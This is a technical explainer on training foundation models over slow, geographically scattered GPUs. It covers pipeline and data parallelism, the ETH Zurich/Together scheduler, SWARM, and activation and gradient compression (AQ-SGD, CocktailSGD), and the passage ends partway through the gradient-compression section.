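# Training foundation models over slow, scattered GPUs: the work of Together, ETH Zurich and Stanford

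## Why training needs fast networks, and who tried to do without them

Decentralized training means training a single neural network on computers in different places, connected by ordinary internet links. Companies normally train large networks inside a data center, where thousands of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, exchange data over very fast dedicated cables. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers working with Ce Zhang at ETH Zurich, along with colleagues at Stanford and a young company called Together, wrote three papers investigating how much of that speed training needs.

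One idea for overseeing AI is to track large computing clusters, but this works less well if developers can train a strong model on chips scattered over several countries.

All three papers deal with foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, is the standard example from those years. The initial training, called pretraining, takes much longer and needs far more computing than the adaptation, called fine-tuning, so success at fine-tuning over a slow network does not guarantee success at pretraining.

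### What happens in one training step

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers with its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer.

A training step starts with the forward pass, which runs a batch of text through the model's layers to produce predictions. The software then measures how wrong the predictions are. Next, the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes gradients, which indicate how each parameter should change to lower the error. Finally, the update shifts every parameter a little in that direction. A run repeats this cycle thousands of times with new batches. In the standard method, each cycle starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so different computers can't run different cycles at the same time.

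One GPU is not enough to train a big model. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that training GPT-3 on a single V100, a data center GPU of the period, would take about 288 years. GPT-3 also doesn't fit in one GPU's memory. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, and the most memory on any GPU that NVIDIA sold in 2021 was 80 GB. Training also needs memory for gradients and activations.

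### Splitting the model, splitting the data

In *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain how work is usually divided among four machines.

In pipeline parallelism with two machines, machine 1 holds the first half of the layers and machine 2 holds the second half. Machine 1 runs its layers and sends the activations to machine 2, which finishes the forward pass and starts the backward one. When machine 2 has worked back to its first layer, it sends machine 1 the gradients of those activations, which measure how the error would change if the activations were slightly different. Machine 1 needs these gradients to compute the gradients of its own parameters.

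If the whole batch moved through as one block, one machine would always be idle. So the software cuts the batch into micro-batches, and machine 1 starts on the next one while machine 2 works on the previous one. Some idling remains at the start and end of each batch, because the pipeline has to fill and then drain before the update. For a simple schedule with p stages and m micro-batches, Narayanan and colleagues put the idle time at (p − 1)/m of the useful time. With eight micro-batches, that is an eighth of the useful time for two stages and seven eighths for eight stages, or nearly half of the total time in the eight-stage case.

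Machines 3 and 4 form a second pipeline with the same layers but process different text, an arrangement called data parallelism. After the backward pass, machines 1 and 3 have different gradients for the same parameters, so they average those gradients, and machines 2 and 4 do the same. Both copies of the model then make the same update and stay identical.

Three kinds of data therefore cross the network:

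| Traffic | Route in the example | How often | Size grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (forward) | 1 to 2, 3 to 4 | every micro-batch | amount of text, width of the layers |
| Activation gradients (backward) | 2 to 1, 4 to 3 | every micro-batch | amount of text, width of the layers |
| Parameter gradients | between 1 and 3, between 2 and 4 | once per update | number of parameters each machine holds |

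Each kind of traffic between machines is large. Binhang Yuan (2023) reports in *Accommodating LLM Training over Decentralized Computational Resources* that GPT-3's forward activations at one cut between machines come to 24 MB per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). A batch of a million tokens would therefore send 24 GB forward across each cut and about as much back, though parallel pipelines share that load. Parameter gradients can create even more traffic. When Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, traffic between the two halves of the cluster reached 892 GB per second for the pipelines and 13 TB per second for data parallelism.

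### The arithmetic of a slow link

The gradients of a model with 6 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, fill 12 GB, or 96 gigabits. Sending them once takes about one second over a data center link of 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), 96 seconds at 1 Gbps, and 16 minutes at 100 megabits per second (Mbps), the speed of a decent home connection. With only two copies of the model, each machine sends 12 GB per update. With many copies, that amount approaches 24 GB, because each machine first sends out its gradients in pieces for others to average and then passes on the piece it averaged itself.

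According to an estimate in Yuan's lecture, pretraining a 6.7-billion-parameter model takes roughly 200 hours of computing on 32 machines with four A100 GPUs each, and every machine sends and receives 4 petabytes. Moving that much data takes 93 hours at 100 Gbps and 930 hours at 10 Gbps.

These are rough numbers from a slide, and the total time is less than the sum of computing and communication, because a GPU can compute while the network is busy. Good software can overlap most of the 93 hours of communication with the 200 hours of computing, but it can't do the same for 930 hours. By the same arithmetic, a 1 Gbps link would need 9,300 hours, more than a year, for a job whose computing takes just over a week. Larger models don't avoid the problem. Yuan estimates that a 175-billion-parameter model on 196 larger machines would need about 400 hours of computing and 279 hours of communication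 at 100 Gbps, a worse ratio than for the small model.

Real long-distance links are slower than 10 Gbps. In *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) measured speeds of 0.3 to 1.3 Gbps between eight Amazon cloud regions in North America, Europe and Asia. According to figures collected by Wang and colleagues, volunteers' connections typically run at 10 to 400 Mbps. Distance also adds latency, the time even a very short message takes to arrive. Between the cloud regions, latency ranged from 10 to 250 milliseconds.

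### Why Megatron and DeepSpeed need a data center

The two standard systems for training large models in 2022 were NVIDIA's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and the ETH group used both as baselines. Both support pipeline and data parallelism, but each is best known for a method that requires much more communication between GPUs.

Megatron uses tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across several GPUs. Each GPU computes a slice of the layer's output, and the GPUs must combine their slices before any of them can continue. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the numbers from every GPU and gives each GPU the result. Narayanan and colleagues count two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A 24-layer model therefore needs 96 all-reduces for each micro-batch, while a two-stage pipeline needs one transfer forward and one back. On a link with 250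 milliseconds of latency, the 96 all-reduces would add at least 24 seconds of waiting, not counting the time to send the data.

DeepSpeed uses ZeRO stage 3, also known as fully sharded data parallelism. Each GPU permanently stores only a fraction of every layer's parameters. Just before a layer runs, the GPUs send each other the missing pieces, which they discard afterwards. This saves a great deal of memory but requires more communication. As *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes, the GPUs collect every parameter twice per micro-batch, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, and then combine the gradients. For the 6-billion-parameter model, each GPU transfers about 36 GB per micro-batch, which takes nearly five minutes at 1 Gbps. With plain data parallelism, each GPU transfers 24 GB only once per update, however many micro-batches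 the update covers.

Uneven links are a problem as well as slow ones. Yuan and colleagues point out that the communication libraries under both systems assume equal links. In a collective operation such as an all-reduce, every machine waits for the slowest participant, so a single bad connection delays the entire group, and these methods run such operations at every layer. A pipeline tolerates uneven links better because each machine communicates only with its neighbors, and one can choose which machines are neighbors. Putting more layers on each machine also helps, because it adds computation without adding to the activations the machine sends. But a model has a limited number of layers to divide, so a pipeline alone can't use a large number of GPUs and has to be combined with data parallelism.

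The group's own tuning supports this argument. Yuan and colleagues tried Megatron with every allowed mix of the three forms of parallelism on 64 GPUs, in five network settings. The best mix included tensor parallelism only in the ordinary data center. In the other four settings, it used eight pipeline stages and eight copies of the model, without tensor parallelism. DeepSpeed's fully sharded mode also performed worse in those four settings than a combination of pipelines and a lighter form of sharding. The baselines in the group's later comparison therefore already used the two network-friendly methods, which makes that comparison much fairer than one against the systems' default settings.

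Newer hardware has not removed the constraint. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues at NVIDIA, who tested on up to 12,288 recent GPUs, wrote that tensor parallelism is still fast only among GPUs connected by NVLink, the company's short-range connection. For sharded parameters, they advise keeping the exchanges that happen at every micro-batch on the fast links and sending the once-per-update averaging over the slower ones.

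### Idle GPUs and the people who wanted them

The case for training over slow networks is mostly that fast ones are expensive and that so many GPUs sit outside them. Yuan and colleagues put the price of one GPT-3 training run on Amazon's cloud at $4 million. For contrast, they note that the industry shipped 101 million graphics processors in the last quarter of 2021, and they give an estimate that electricity and cooling for a V100 cost its owner 50 to 100 times less than renting an equivalent one at Amazon's discount rate. Both figures make the idea look somewhat better than it is, because most of those processors are in ordinary PCs and are far less powerful than a V100, and the running costs leave out the price of the card.

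The project to imitate was Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers. In April 2020 its more than 700,000 volunteers supplied 2.43 exaFLOP/s, or 2.43 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, according to *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021). Protein simulations split into hundreds of thousands of independent tasks. A volunteer's computer downloads one, works on it alone and sends back the result. But Ryabinin and Gusev (2020) stressed in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* that training does not split into independent tasks like these. The internet is also 100 to 1,000 times slower than the links in a typical supercomputer.

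Ryabinin and Gusev's project, Learning@home, got around this with an unusual network made of many small "expert" parts. Diskin and colleagues' system, DeDLOC, had 40 volunteers train a language model together using only data parallelism. Yuan and colleagues thought neither went far enough, because pure data parallelism fails once a model is too big for a single device, and the expert networks had so far run only on small datasets. They wanted to train a standard GPT-style model without changing its design.

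Binhang Yuan and Yongjun He, from Zhang's lab at ETH, were that paper's first authors. Their co-authors included Percy Liang, Christopher Ré and Tri Dao at Stanford, and Beidi Chen of Carnegie Mellon University and Meta. In June 2022, Zhang, Liang and Ré founded Together with the entrepreneur Vipul Ved Prakash, who became its chief executive (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In *Together's $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, Prakash (2023) wrote that they started the company because the cost of GPU clusters was concentrating foundation models in a handful of corporations, and they wanted an open, decentralized alternative. Together also provided the computing for the scheduling paper. Zhang, Liang and Ré therefore had a commercial interest in the finding that slow networks could work, though that is no reason to distrust the measurements.

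Together soon had a working pool of idle machines. Together AI's *HELM* (2022) describes the Together Research Computer, which combined spare GPUs at Stanford, ETH Zurich, the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the Open Science Grid and the cloud company Crusoe, with more than 200 petaFLOP/s in total. The academic clusters had over 2,000 GPUs, and hundreds of them were often unused for several hours a day, though this was less common just before a conference deadline. The pool's first big job was to run ten open language models through a Stanford benchmark. The models were already trained, and each benchmark question could be answered independently, so the job was more like protein folding than pretraining. Together's stated next aim was to use the pool for training.

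Together AI's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), a blog post about the group's first two papers, identifies network bandwidth as the main obstacle. Yuan and colleagues send all three kinds of traffic uncompressed and assign work to GPUs so that the heavy exchanges run over the faster links. Wang and colleagues' method, AQ-SGD, compresses the activations and activation gradients that pass between pipeline stages. In *CocktailSGD*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compress the parameter gradients that copies of a model exchange.

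## Deciding which GPU does what: the scheduler

Long-distance links differ a lot in speed, and shorter links aren't always faster. In the measurements by Yuan and colleagues, Ohio and London exchanged data at 1.05 Gbps, while Virginia, which is closer to London, exchanged data with it at only 0.364 Gbps. If a training job assigns work to its GPUs at random, some heavy exchange will probably land on a slow link, and the other machines will wait for it. The scheduler takes the network measurements as input and looks for the arrangement with the least waiting.

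### Tasklets and layouts

The unit of work is the tasklet, the forward and backward computation for one micro-batch at one pipeline stage. With eight stages and eight pipelines, the tasklets form an eight-by-eight grid, with one cell for each of 64 GPUs. Each row is one pipeline. The GPUs in a column hold copies of the same stage and average their gradients. A layout is an assignment of GPUs to cells. The user sets the number of rows and columns beforehand.

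Two matrices describe the network, one holding the delay α between each pair of GPUs and the other the bandwidth β. Upload and download speeds can differ, but the two GPUs in a pair send each other equal amounts of data, so Yuan and colleagues average the two directions.

### What a layout costs

Take the columns first. In a group of D GPUs, each GPU averages one slice, 1/D of the gradients, and returns the result to the others. If the gradients of one stage fill c bytes, one GPU's cost is

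sum over the other GPUs in its group of 2 × (α + c / (D × β))

The group has to wait for its slowest member, so the time it takes is the largest of these sums. All groups average at the same time, so averaging for the whole model takes as long as the slowest group.

For the rows, when two groups hold neighboring stages, each GPU in one group needs a partner in the other. Sending *a* bytes of activations forward and the same amount of gradients back takes each pair 2 × (α + *a*/β). The scheduler picks the matching whose slowest pair is as fast as possible. Known algorithms can find this matching quickly. The slowest pair's time then measures how long communication between the two groups would take if they were neighbors.

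The scheduler still has to choose the order of the stages. The pipeline must visit every group once, without returning to the start, in the least total communication time. This is the open-loop version of the traveling salesman problem, which is hard to solve for large numbers of stops. With eight groups it is easy, since there are only 20,160 orders to compare.

The cost of a layout is the gradient cost plus the pipeline cost. Computing time is left out because Yuan and colleagues assume identical GPUs with equal shares of the work, so computing takes equally long in every layout. The "heterogeneous environments" in their title are uneven networks, and the cost model would not hold for a pool of mixed gaming cards.

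### An example with four GPUs

The following example uses the paper's formulas and its figures for Tokyo and London, but the arithmetic is not from the paper. Each city has two GPUs. The link between GPUs in the same city runs at 2 Gbps with 5 ms of delay, and the link between the cities runs at 0.366 Gbps with 210 ms of delay. The model has 1.3 billion parameters split into two stages, so each stage has 1.3 GB of gradients. A micro-batch is one sequence of 2,048 tokens, and its activations take up 8.4 MB.

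One layout puts the first stage in Tokyo and the second in London, so the gradients stay within each city and the activations travel between continents. The other gives each city a complete pipeline, so the activations stay local and the gradients travel.

| Cost per step | Averaging within each city | Averaging across cities |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 5.2 s | 28.8 s |
| Activations and their gradients | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
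| Total | 6.0 s | 28.9 s |

We can check the top left number by hand. Each GPU is in charge of half of the 1.3 GB, which is 5.2 gigabits. Sending that at 2 Gbps takes 2.6 seconds, and the exchange happens twice, so the total is 5.2 seconds.

These totals assume one micro-batch per pipeline. Each additional micro-batch adds 0.8 seconds to the first layout and less than 0.1 seconds to the second. If the GPUs can't overlap any of this traffic with computation, the second layout becomes faster at about 33 micro-batches. That number is realistic, since the experiments below used batches of 1,024 to 4,096 sequences, or 128 to 512 per pipeline with eight pipelines. Overlap shifts this threshold by an amount that depends on how long the GPUs compute. The paper defines activation volume per micro-batch, so its formula, taken literally, counts only one micro-batch and favors layouts that keep gradient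 traffic fast.

### Searching for a good layout

There are about 4.5 × 10^47 ways to divide 64 GPUs into eight groups of eight. Many are equivalent because GPUs in the same city are interchangeable, but too many remain to check one by one. Yuan and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate groupings. It repeatedly picks two at random, combines them into a new one, and improves the result by swapping GPUs between groups. If the new grouping scores better than the worst one in the pool, it replaces it.

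The quality of the search depends on which swaps the program tries. The standard choice is the Kernighan–Lin algorithm, which scores a swap by adding up the weights of all the two GPUs' links inside and outside their groups. It works poorly here, probably because training time depends on the slowest link and not on the sum, so a swap can improve the score without making a training step faster.

The paper's own rule starts from the *fastest* link inside a group. That link is wasted because the group has to wait for its slowest link. If one of the two GPUs it connects moves to another group, the averaging time will hardly change, and the fast link can then pass activations between the two groups. For any two groups, the program therefore considers swapping only the GPUs at the ends of each group's fastest link, which leaves four possible swaps. It scores each swap by how much faster the freed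 link is than an average link between the groups.

In a comparison over three random seeds, Kernighan–Lin gave layouts with lower costs than random ones, and the new rule gave clearly lower costs than Kernighan–Lin. The comparison used costs estimated from the formulas, not measured training times.

### Sending while computing

The rest of the system is designed to keep the GPUs from sitting idle during transfers. Each stage receives, computes and sends on three separate CUDA streams, which are queues of work that a GPU can process side by side. While a GPU computes on one micro-batch, it receives the next and sends the previous one.

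Overlapping computation with communication can at most double the speed, because a step still takes as long as the longer of the two. On a slow network, communication takes longer, so speeding up training further means communicating less or using better links, which the scheduler selects.

### Five networks on 64 GPUs

Yuan and colleagues tested all this on V100 GPUs in five network settings:

| Setting | Faster links | Slower links |
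|---|---|---|
| One data center, reserved machines | 300 GB/s within a machine | 25 Gbps between machines |
| One data center, cheaper spot machines | 100 Gbps within a machine | 10 Gbps between machines |
| Two data centers, Ohio and Virginia | 10 Gbps | 1.12 Gbps, 10 ms |
| Four US regions | 2 Gbps, 5 ms | 1.0–1.3 Gbps, 10–70 ms |
| Eight regions on three continents | 2 Gbps, 5 ms | 0.3–1.3 Gbps, 10–250 ms |

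(The paper gives 64 GPUs for every setting, but the spot machines it lists add up to 48.)

The two single-data-center settings used the actual network, while the team simulated the distance between machines in the other three. Scripts in the code repository, DS3Lab, HazyResearch and CRFM's *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models*, impose chosen delays and bandwidths on the Amazon machines. These values came from real links between regions, but the simulation assumed that the links stay stable. The results therefore don't show what happens when a connection slows down partway through a run, after the scheduler has fixed the layout.

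In the eight-region setting, the system trained a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters up to 4.8 times as fast as Megatron and 3.6 times as fast as DeepSpeed. In the other settings it was 1.2 to 2.5 times as fast. The scheduler made training up to 2.7 times as fast as placing the GPUs at random, with the largest gain in the eight-region setting. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 (4.8 / 2.7) of the speedup over Megatron for the overlap and everything else, though the two maximums may come from different batch sizes or model depths.

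The paper gives two ranges for how much slower the eight-region system is than Megatron and DeepSpeed in the reserved data center. Its introduction and results section give 1.7 to 3.5 times, while the opening of its evaluation section gives 1.7 to 2.3 times, which Together AI's blog post repeats. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference, so the wider range is safer to quote. The slowdown shrinks with larger batches and deeper models, which give the GPUs more to compute between transfers, so part of the spread comes from the choice of workload.

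Even a 3.5-fold slowdown is a good result for a network that is up to 100 times slower. But the data center in this comparison was not especially fast. Eight GPUs shared each 25 Gbps connection, a quarter of the 100 Gbps in the earlier estimates for pretraining. A data center with faster connections would probably have widened the gap.

All of these figures measure speed. Yuan and colleagues did not train any model to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. They ran partial training and confirmed that the intermediate results matched, a reasonable shortcut for a method that changes only where the arithmetic happens. But they did not test whether the system could keep running for several weeks.

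### A real run on rented GPUs

In one experiment, the team rented 32 A40 GPUs, each with 48 GB of memory, from the cloud company FluidStack at two US sites and did not alter the network. Links ran at 10 to 12 Gbps within a site, and at 3.7 to 3.9 Gbps with 22 ms of delay between the sites.

The system used 27.4% of the GPUs' combined peak speed on a 40-layer version of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 26.4% on a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 29.7% on one with 13 billion. The paper assumes 50% when it estimates what GPT-3 would cost to train on Amazon's cloud. So the method works outside the laboratory, and with a model ten times larger than in the main tests. But the link between the two sites was about ten times as fast as the slowest intercontinental links, and with two locations there is little for a scheduler to decide. No run in the paper combines real machines with a real worldwide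 network.

In theory, larger models should do better because, as layers get wider, computation grows roughly with the cube of the width and activations only with the square. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call this the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. They put 12 layers on 12 V100s with 500 Mbps links. With small layers, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time. With layers as wide as GPT-3's, they were busy 82% of the time, or 60% with 100 ms of added latency. The law helps only with activations, not with parameter gradients. Together AI expected that closing the gap for a model of GPT-3's size would take more than scheduling, possibly compression.

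### When machines drop out

The scheduler relies on every GPU staying online. If one of the 64 goes offline, its pipeline is missing a stage, and the other GPUs in its column can't finish averaging. Yuan and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest regularly saving checkpoints, copies of the model from which a run can restart.

SWARM solves this by giving up fixed pipelines. Each stage has a pool of machines that hold the same layers. Small programs called routers send each micro-batch through the stages, choosing a machine from the pool at each one and favoring those with the least accumulated processing time. A machine that works twice as fast as another gets twice as many micro-batches. If a machine fails to answer, the router stops sending it work for a few minutes and gives the micro-batch to another machine in the pool. According to an appendix to *SWARM Parallelism*,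 training can continue as long as each stage has one working machine and at least one router is still running. Machines that join download the current parameters from those already serving their stage.

Losing machines can still leave one stage short, so every few minutes the machines compare how much work is waiting at each stage, and one moves from the least busy stage to the busiest. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this by replaying a 32-hour record of machines joining and leaving a real run. In the last hour, throughput without rebalancing was down to 45% of the best possible, compared with 89% when a machine moved every five minutes.

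The real run used 400 T4 GPUs, rented cheaply because the cloud provider could take them back at any moment. For about four weeks they trained a language model on a public text collection, and its learning curve resembled that of a conventional run on 128 A100s. This is much stronger evidence that such training can be sustained than anything in the scheduling paper. But Ryabinin and colleagues also made changes that Yuan and colleagues had ruled out: they compressed activations and gradients to 8 bits and made the 16 layers of each stage share one set of parameters. The model needed as much computation as one with 13 billion parameters but had only 1 billion to synchronize. With shared layers, the T4s reached 92% of the throughput they would have had on a perfect network, compared with 46% with ordinary layers.

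SWARM's routers learn to send more work to nearby machines, because those respond sooner. But unlike the scheduler, SWARM assigns machines to stages by workload rather than location, so nothing keeps the gradient averaging on fast links. In the example with four GPUs, the assignment of GPUs to stages made the difference between 5 and 29 seconds.

### Schedulers for mixed GPUs

SWARM can also mix GPU types. The 400 T4s processed 17.6 samples per second, 56 A100s processed 16.9, and the combined fleet processed 27.3, about four fifths of the sum of the two separate rates. Planning for mixed hardware is harder, because the cost model must include the speed and memory of every GPU.

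Binhang Yuan's later group in Hong Kong built such a planner, *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). It lets each pipeline have its own number of stages, gives stronger GPUs more layers, and gives faster pipelines more data. Its search also handles the reversal in the Tokyo–London example by reserving the fast links for either gradients or activations, depending on which has been the bottleneck in its simulations so far.

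One test compared 40 gaming GPUs of three types with 16 A800 data center GPUs that had nearly the same total peak speed. Across this and two similar comparisons, with models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, the mixed machines averaged 83% of the uniform clusters' throughput when both used ordinary Ethernet. With faster data center networking, the uniform clusters were much faster. The result shows that uneven GPUs are manageable, but the mixed machines had 5.6 Gbps links, so it doesn't show that they would be manageable over home connections.

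Strati, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at ETH Zurich, found that the 2022 scheduler performed worse than their own planner, *Sailor*, on A100s in two US cloud regions. *Sailor*'s plans were 5.9 times as fast for a model with 350 million parameters, and the older scheduler's plans ran out of memory for a model with 2.7 billion. Strati and colleagues attribute these results to the older scheduler's cost function, which ranks layouts by communication time alone and ignores memory.

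The comparison deserves some caution because the throughput figures come from *Sailor*'s simulator, whose estimates of step time were off by about 5% on average in separate tests. *Sailor* also had options that the older scheduler lacks, such as tensor parallelism inside each machine. In a single zone with identical GPUs, the 2022 scheduler was the best of the alternatives, and *Sailor* beat it by only 15%. *Sailor* also turns one of the older method's typical layouts into a fixed rule, keeping gradient averaging within a region and allowing only pipeline traffic to cross between regions.

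*Sailor* also suggests that some spare GPUs are not worth using. When Strati and colleagues gave the scheduler 128 A100s and 128 older V100s to train the small model, it used none of the V100s because they would not have made training faster. Mixing the two types helped when GPUs were scarce or the model was larger. Using one type of GPU in several places gave up to twice the throughput of mixing types in one place.

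Work on such planners has continued through 2026, with broader goals:

- *HexiSeq* (2026) plans training on very long texts. It tries changes between pairs of GPUs and keeps those that lower the estimated cost.
- *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) puts a job in the region with the cheapest electricity if it fits there, and otherwise builds a pipeline across several regions.
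- *Heddle* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, an approach that Yuan and colleagues had suggested for their own problem. Its planner learns offline how to arrange mixed GPUs and can then plan for cluster sizes it has not met before.
- *GeoTrain* (2026) returns to evolutionary search. Its candidates differ in the number of stages, in where the model is cut and in which GPUs take part, all of which the 2022 scheduler took as given.

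## Sending less data: AQ-SGD and CocktailSGD

Even the best layout leaves some traffic on slow links, so the group's other two papers make the messages smaller. AQ-SGD does this for activations and CocktailSGD for parameter gradients. Both use quantization, which represents each number with fewer bits.

### Why rounded activations mislead training

Rounding gradients does little harm if the software rounds up or down at random, with odds that keep the average correct. The errors then largely cancel over many steps. Activations are different because the next machine puts them through nonlinear calculations, so rounded activations that are correct on average can still produce gradients that are wrong on average.

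In a toy example that is not from the paper, a single parameter w multiplies the activation a to predict a target y. Training minimizes half the squared error, so the gradient for w is (wa − y) × a. With a = 0.3, y = 0.3 and w = 1, the prediction is perfect and the gradient is zero. If the sender rounds a to 1 with a probability of 30% and to 0 otherwise, the average activation is still 0.3, but the gradient is 0.7 when a is rounded to 1 and 0 when it is rounded to 0. The average gradient is 0.21, so training pushes w away from the correct value.

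Wang and colleagues point out that the two earlier methods with convergence proofs, AC-GC and TinyScript (which Zhang co-authored), assumed that this bias did not exist. When they fine-tuned models with directly quantized activations, the models often ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

### Sending only the change

AQ-SGD relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually goes through the same dataset several times. Between two passes the model changes only a little, and so do the activations for any given example. The method works as follows:

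1. When an example comes up for the first time, machine 1 sends its activations in full precision, and both machines save a copy, m.
2. When the example comes up again, machine 1 computes the new activations a and sends only Q(a − m), the rounded change.
3. Both machines add that change to their copies, so m becomes m + Q(a − m), and machine 2 uses the new m as its input.

Rounding the changes causes less error because they span a smaller range than the activations. Two bits can represent four intervals. If the activations lie between −1 and 1, each interval is 0.5 wide, and rounding to its middle gives an error of up to 0.25. If the changes lie between −0.02 and 0.02, each interval is 0.01 wide, and the error is at most 0.005.

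The rounding errors also don't build up from pass to pass, because Machine 1 compares the new activations with the rounded copy rather than the exact old ones. The next change therefore includes whatever the last rounding missed. As training settles, the changes shrink and so do the rounding errors, which helps training settle further.

Machine 2 simply rounds the gradients it sends back, using 4 to 8 bits instead of the 2 to 4 bits used for activations. There is more time to send them because the backward pass takes about three times as long to compute as the forward pass.

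### What the proof covers

The standard guarantee for the basic form of training, known as stochastic gradient descent or SGD, is that the squared size of the gradient, averaged over T updates, shrinks at a rate of O(1/√T), meaning at least in proportion to 1/√T. A gradient near zero means that the run has settled. Wang and colleagues prove the same rate for AQ-SGD without assuming unbiased gradients. Up to a constant factor, their bound is

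[(C + L)(f₁ − f\*) + σ² + (cG)²] / √T

Here f₁ − f\* is the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible one, L limits how quickly the gradient can change, σ² is the noise from picking examples at random, and G limits the size of the gradients. c is the rounding error as a fraction of the message's size, and C is proportional to c × N / √(1 − 2c²), where N is the number of training examples. Without rounding, c and C are zero and the ordinary SGD bound remains.

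The theorem assumes conditions quite different from those in the experiments. It requires c to be below √(1/2), or about 0.71. By the paper's simple estimate, that takes 6 bits per number for a message of a thousand numbers, 11 bits for a million and 16 bits for a billion, while the experiments used 2 to 4 bits. Wang and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would lower these requirements. The proof is also for plain SGD, while the experiments used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter.

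The bound's dependence on N is another weakness. After k passes over the data, T equals kN, so the part of the bound that contains C is proportional to √(N/k). With thousands of examples and about ten passes, the bound probably guarantees very little. The proof gives a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence for using it comes from the experiments.

### Fine-tuning at 100 Mbps

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 1.5 billion parameters each: DeBERTa on two text classification tasks, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and on abstracts of scientific papers. Each model ran as an eight-stage pipeline on eight V100s, and software limited the bandwidth between them. The table gives GPT-2's training speed relative to uncompressed training at 10 Gbps:

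| Bandwidth | Uncompressed (32 bits) | AQ-SGD, 3 bits forward, 6 back | AQ-SGD, 4 bits forward, 8 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbps | 100% | 105% | 105% |
| 1 Gbps | 84% | 105% | 103% |
| 500 Mbps | 71% | 103% | 103% |
| 300 Mbps | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 Mbps | 13% | 89% | 79% |

With 3-bit activations, a network 100 times slower makes training only 1.18 times slower, the figure the paper highlights. With 4-bit activations, training is 1.33 times slower. The slowdown is small because most of the communication happens while the GPUs are computing. At 200 Mbps, the 4-bit activations of one micro-batch take 31 milliseconds to send, while the forward pass takes 45. At 100 Mbps, they take 63 milliseconds, so the GPUs start to wait. Sending them in 32 bits at that speed would take about half a second.

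AQ-SGD ran no faster than direct quantization, but the model learned better. It needed almost as few steps as uncompressed training, while direct quantization at low precision ended with a clearly worse model or diverged. AQ-SGD reached the same loss (the error that training minimizes) up to 4.3 times as fast as uncompressed training. In a further test on 32 GPUs, with four copies of the model, the team also compressed the parameter gradients to 4 bits with an existing method, QuantizedAdam, which raised the speedup to 4.9 times.

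These speedups are measured against a baseline that sends 32-bit numbers. They would be smaller against the many systems that already halve the traffic by sending 16-bit numbers. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) notes that studies of gradient compression often use the same 32-bit baseline. Wang and colleagues suggest that training across distant sites would be almost as fast as in a data center, but their tests limited only bandwidth and did not include the latency of real long-distance links.

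### A terabyte of old activations

The saved activations take up about 1 TB for the GPT-2 model. Loading a saved copy from a solid-state drive takes 12 milliseconds, and the software can do it during the previous computation, so speed is not a problem. When training uses several copies of the model, each one stores only the activations for its own share of the examples. Reshuffling the data between passes then means moving saved activations across the network, so Wang and colleagues advise shuffling once or rarely.

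AQ-SGD is a worse fit for pretraining. Developers usually show a model most of its pretraining text only once, and AQ-SGD sends every example in full the first time, so it would save nothing on the forward activations. It would also need an impractical amount of storage. At 24 MB per 1,000 tokens, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would fill about 7 petabytes on each side of every cut.

Even some fine-tuning jobs are out of reach. He, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *TAH-Quant*, tried five tasks and could run AQ-SGD on only two. One dataset of 110,000 programming exercises needed too much storage, and the other two tasks used each example once. Binhang Yuan, a lead author of AQ-SGD, also worked on this successor, which stores nothing and rounds each message more carefully:

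- It divides the activations into small groups, each with its own scale, so one extreme value can't spoil the precision of the rest.
- It gives 4 bits to tokens whose activations are spread evenly and 3 bits to tokens where a few values dominate.
- If the largest value in a group is more than twice the second largest, it first mixes the group's values with a Hadamard transform, a reversible operation that spreads the extreme value over the whole group.

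At 100 Mbps, TAH-Quant trained GPT-2 at 4,045 tokens per second, compared with 3,310 for AQ-SGD and 751 without compression. He and colleagues also used TAH-Quant to pretrain a model with 3 billion parameters, and its loss stayed close to that of a 16-bit run. But they stopped after 6,000 steps, or about 0.8 billion tokens, and they acknowledge that longer pretraining is untested. Their proof assumes that rounding distorts the gradients only moderately, an assumption that AQ-SGD was designed to avoid. The assumption held when they checked it on a model with 2 billion parameters.

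### Three ways to shrink a gradient

Parameter gradients are less sensitive than activations but far larger. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from the CocktailSGD paper in which fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with four machines means moving 915.5 TB. According to the same paper, no single method compresses by more than a factor of 10 without hurting training, so CocktailSGD applies three in sequence.

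Random sparsification sends a random selection of the numbers. Describing the selection takes almost no data, because every machine can reproduce it from a single random seed. But the method drops large and small values alike.

Top-K sparsification sends the K values largest in magnitude, which preserves much more of the update. Finding them takes computation, and the receiver also needs their positions. The sender can attach an index to each value or send a bitmap, with one bit per candidate marking whether it is included.

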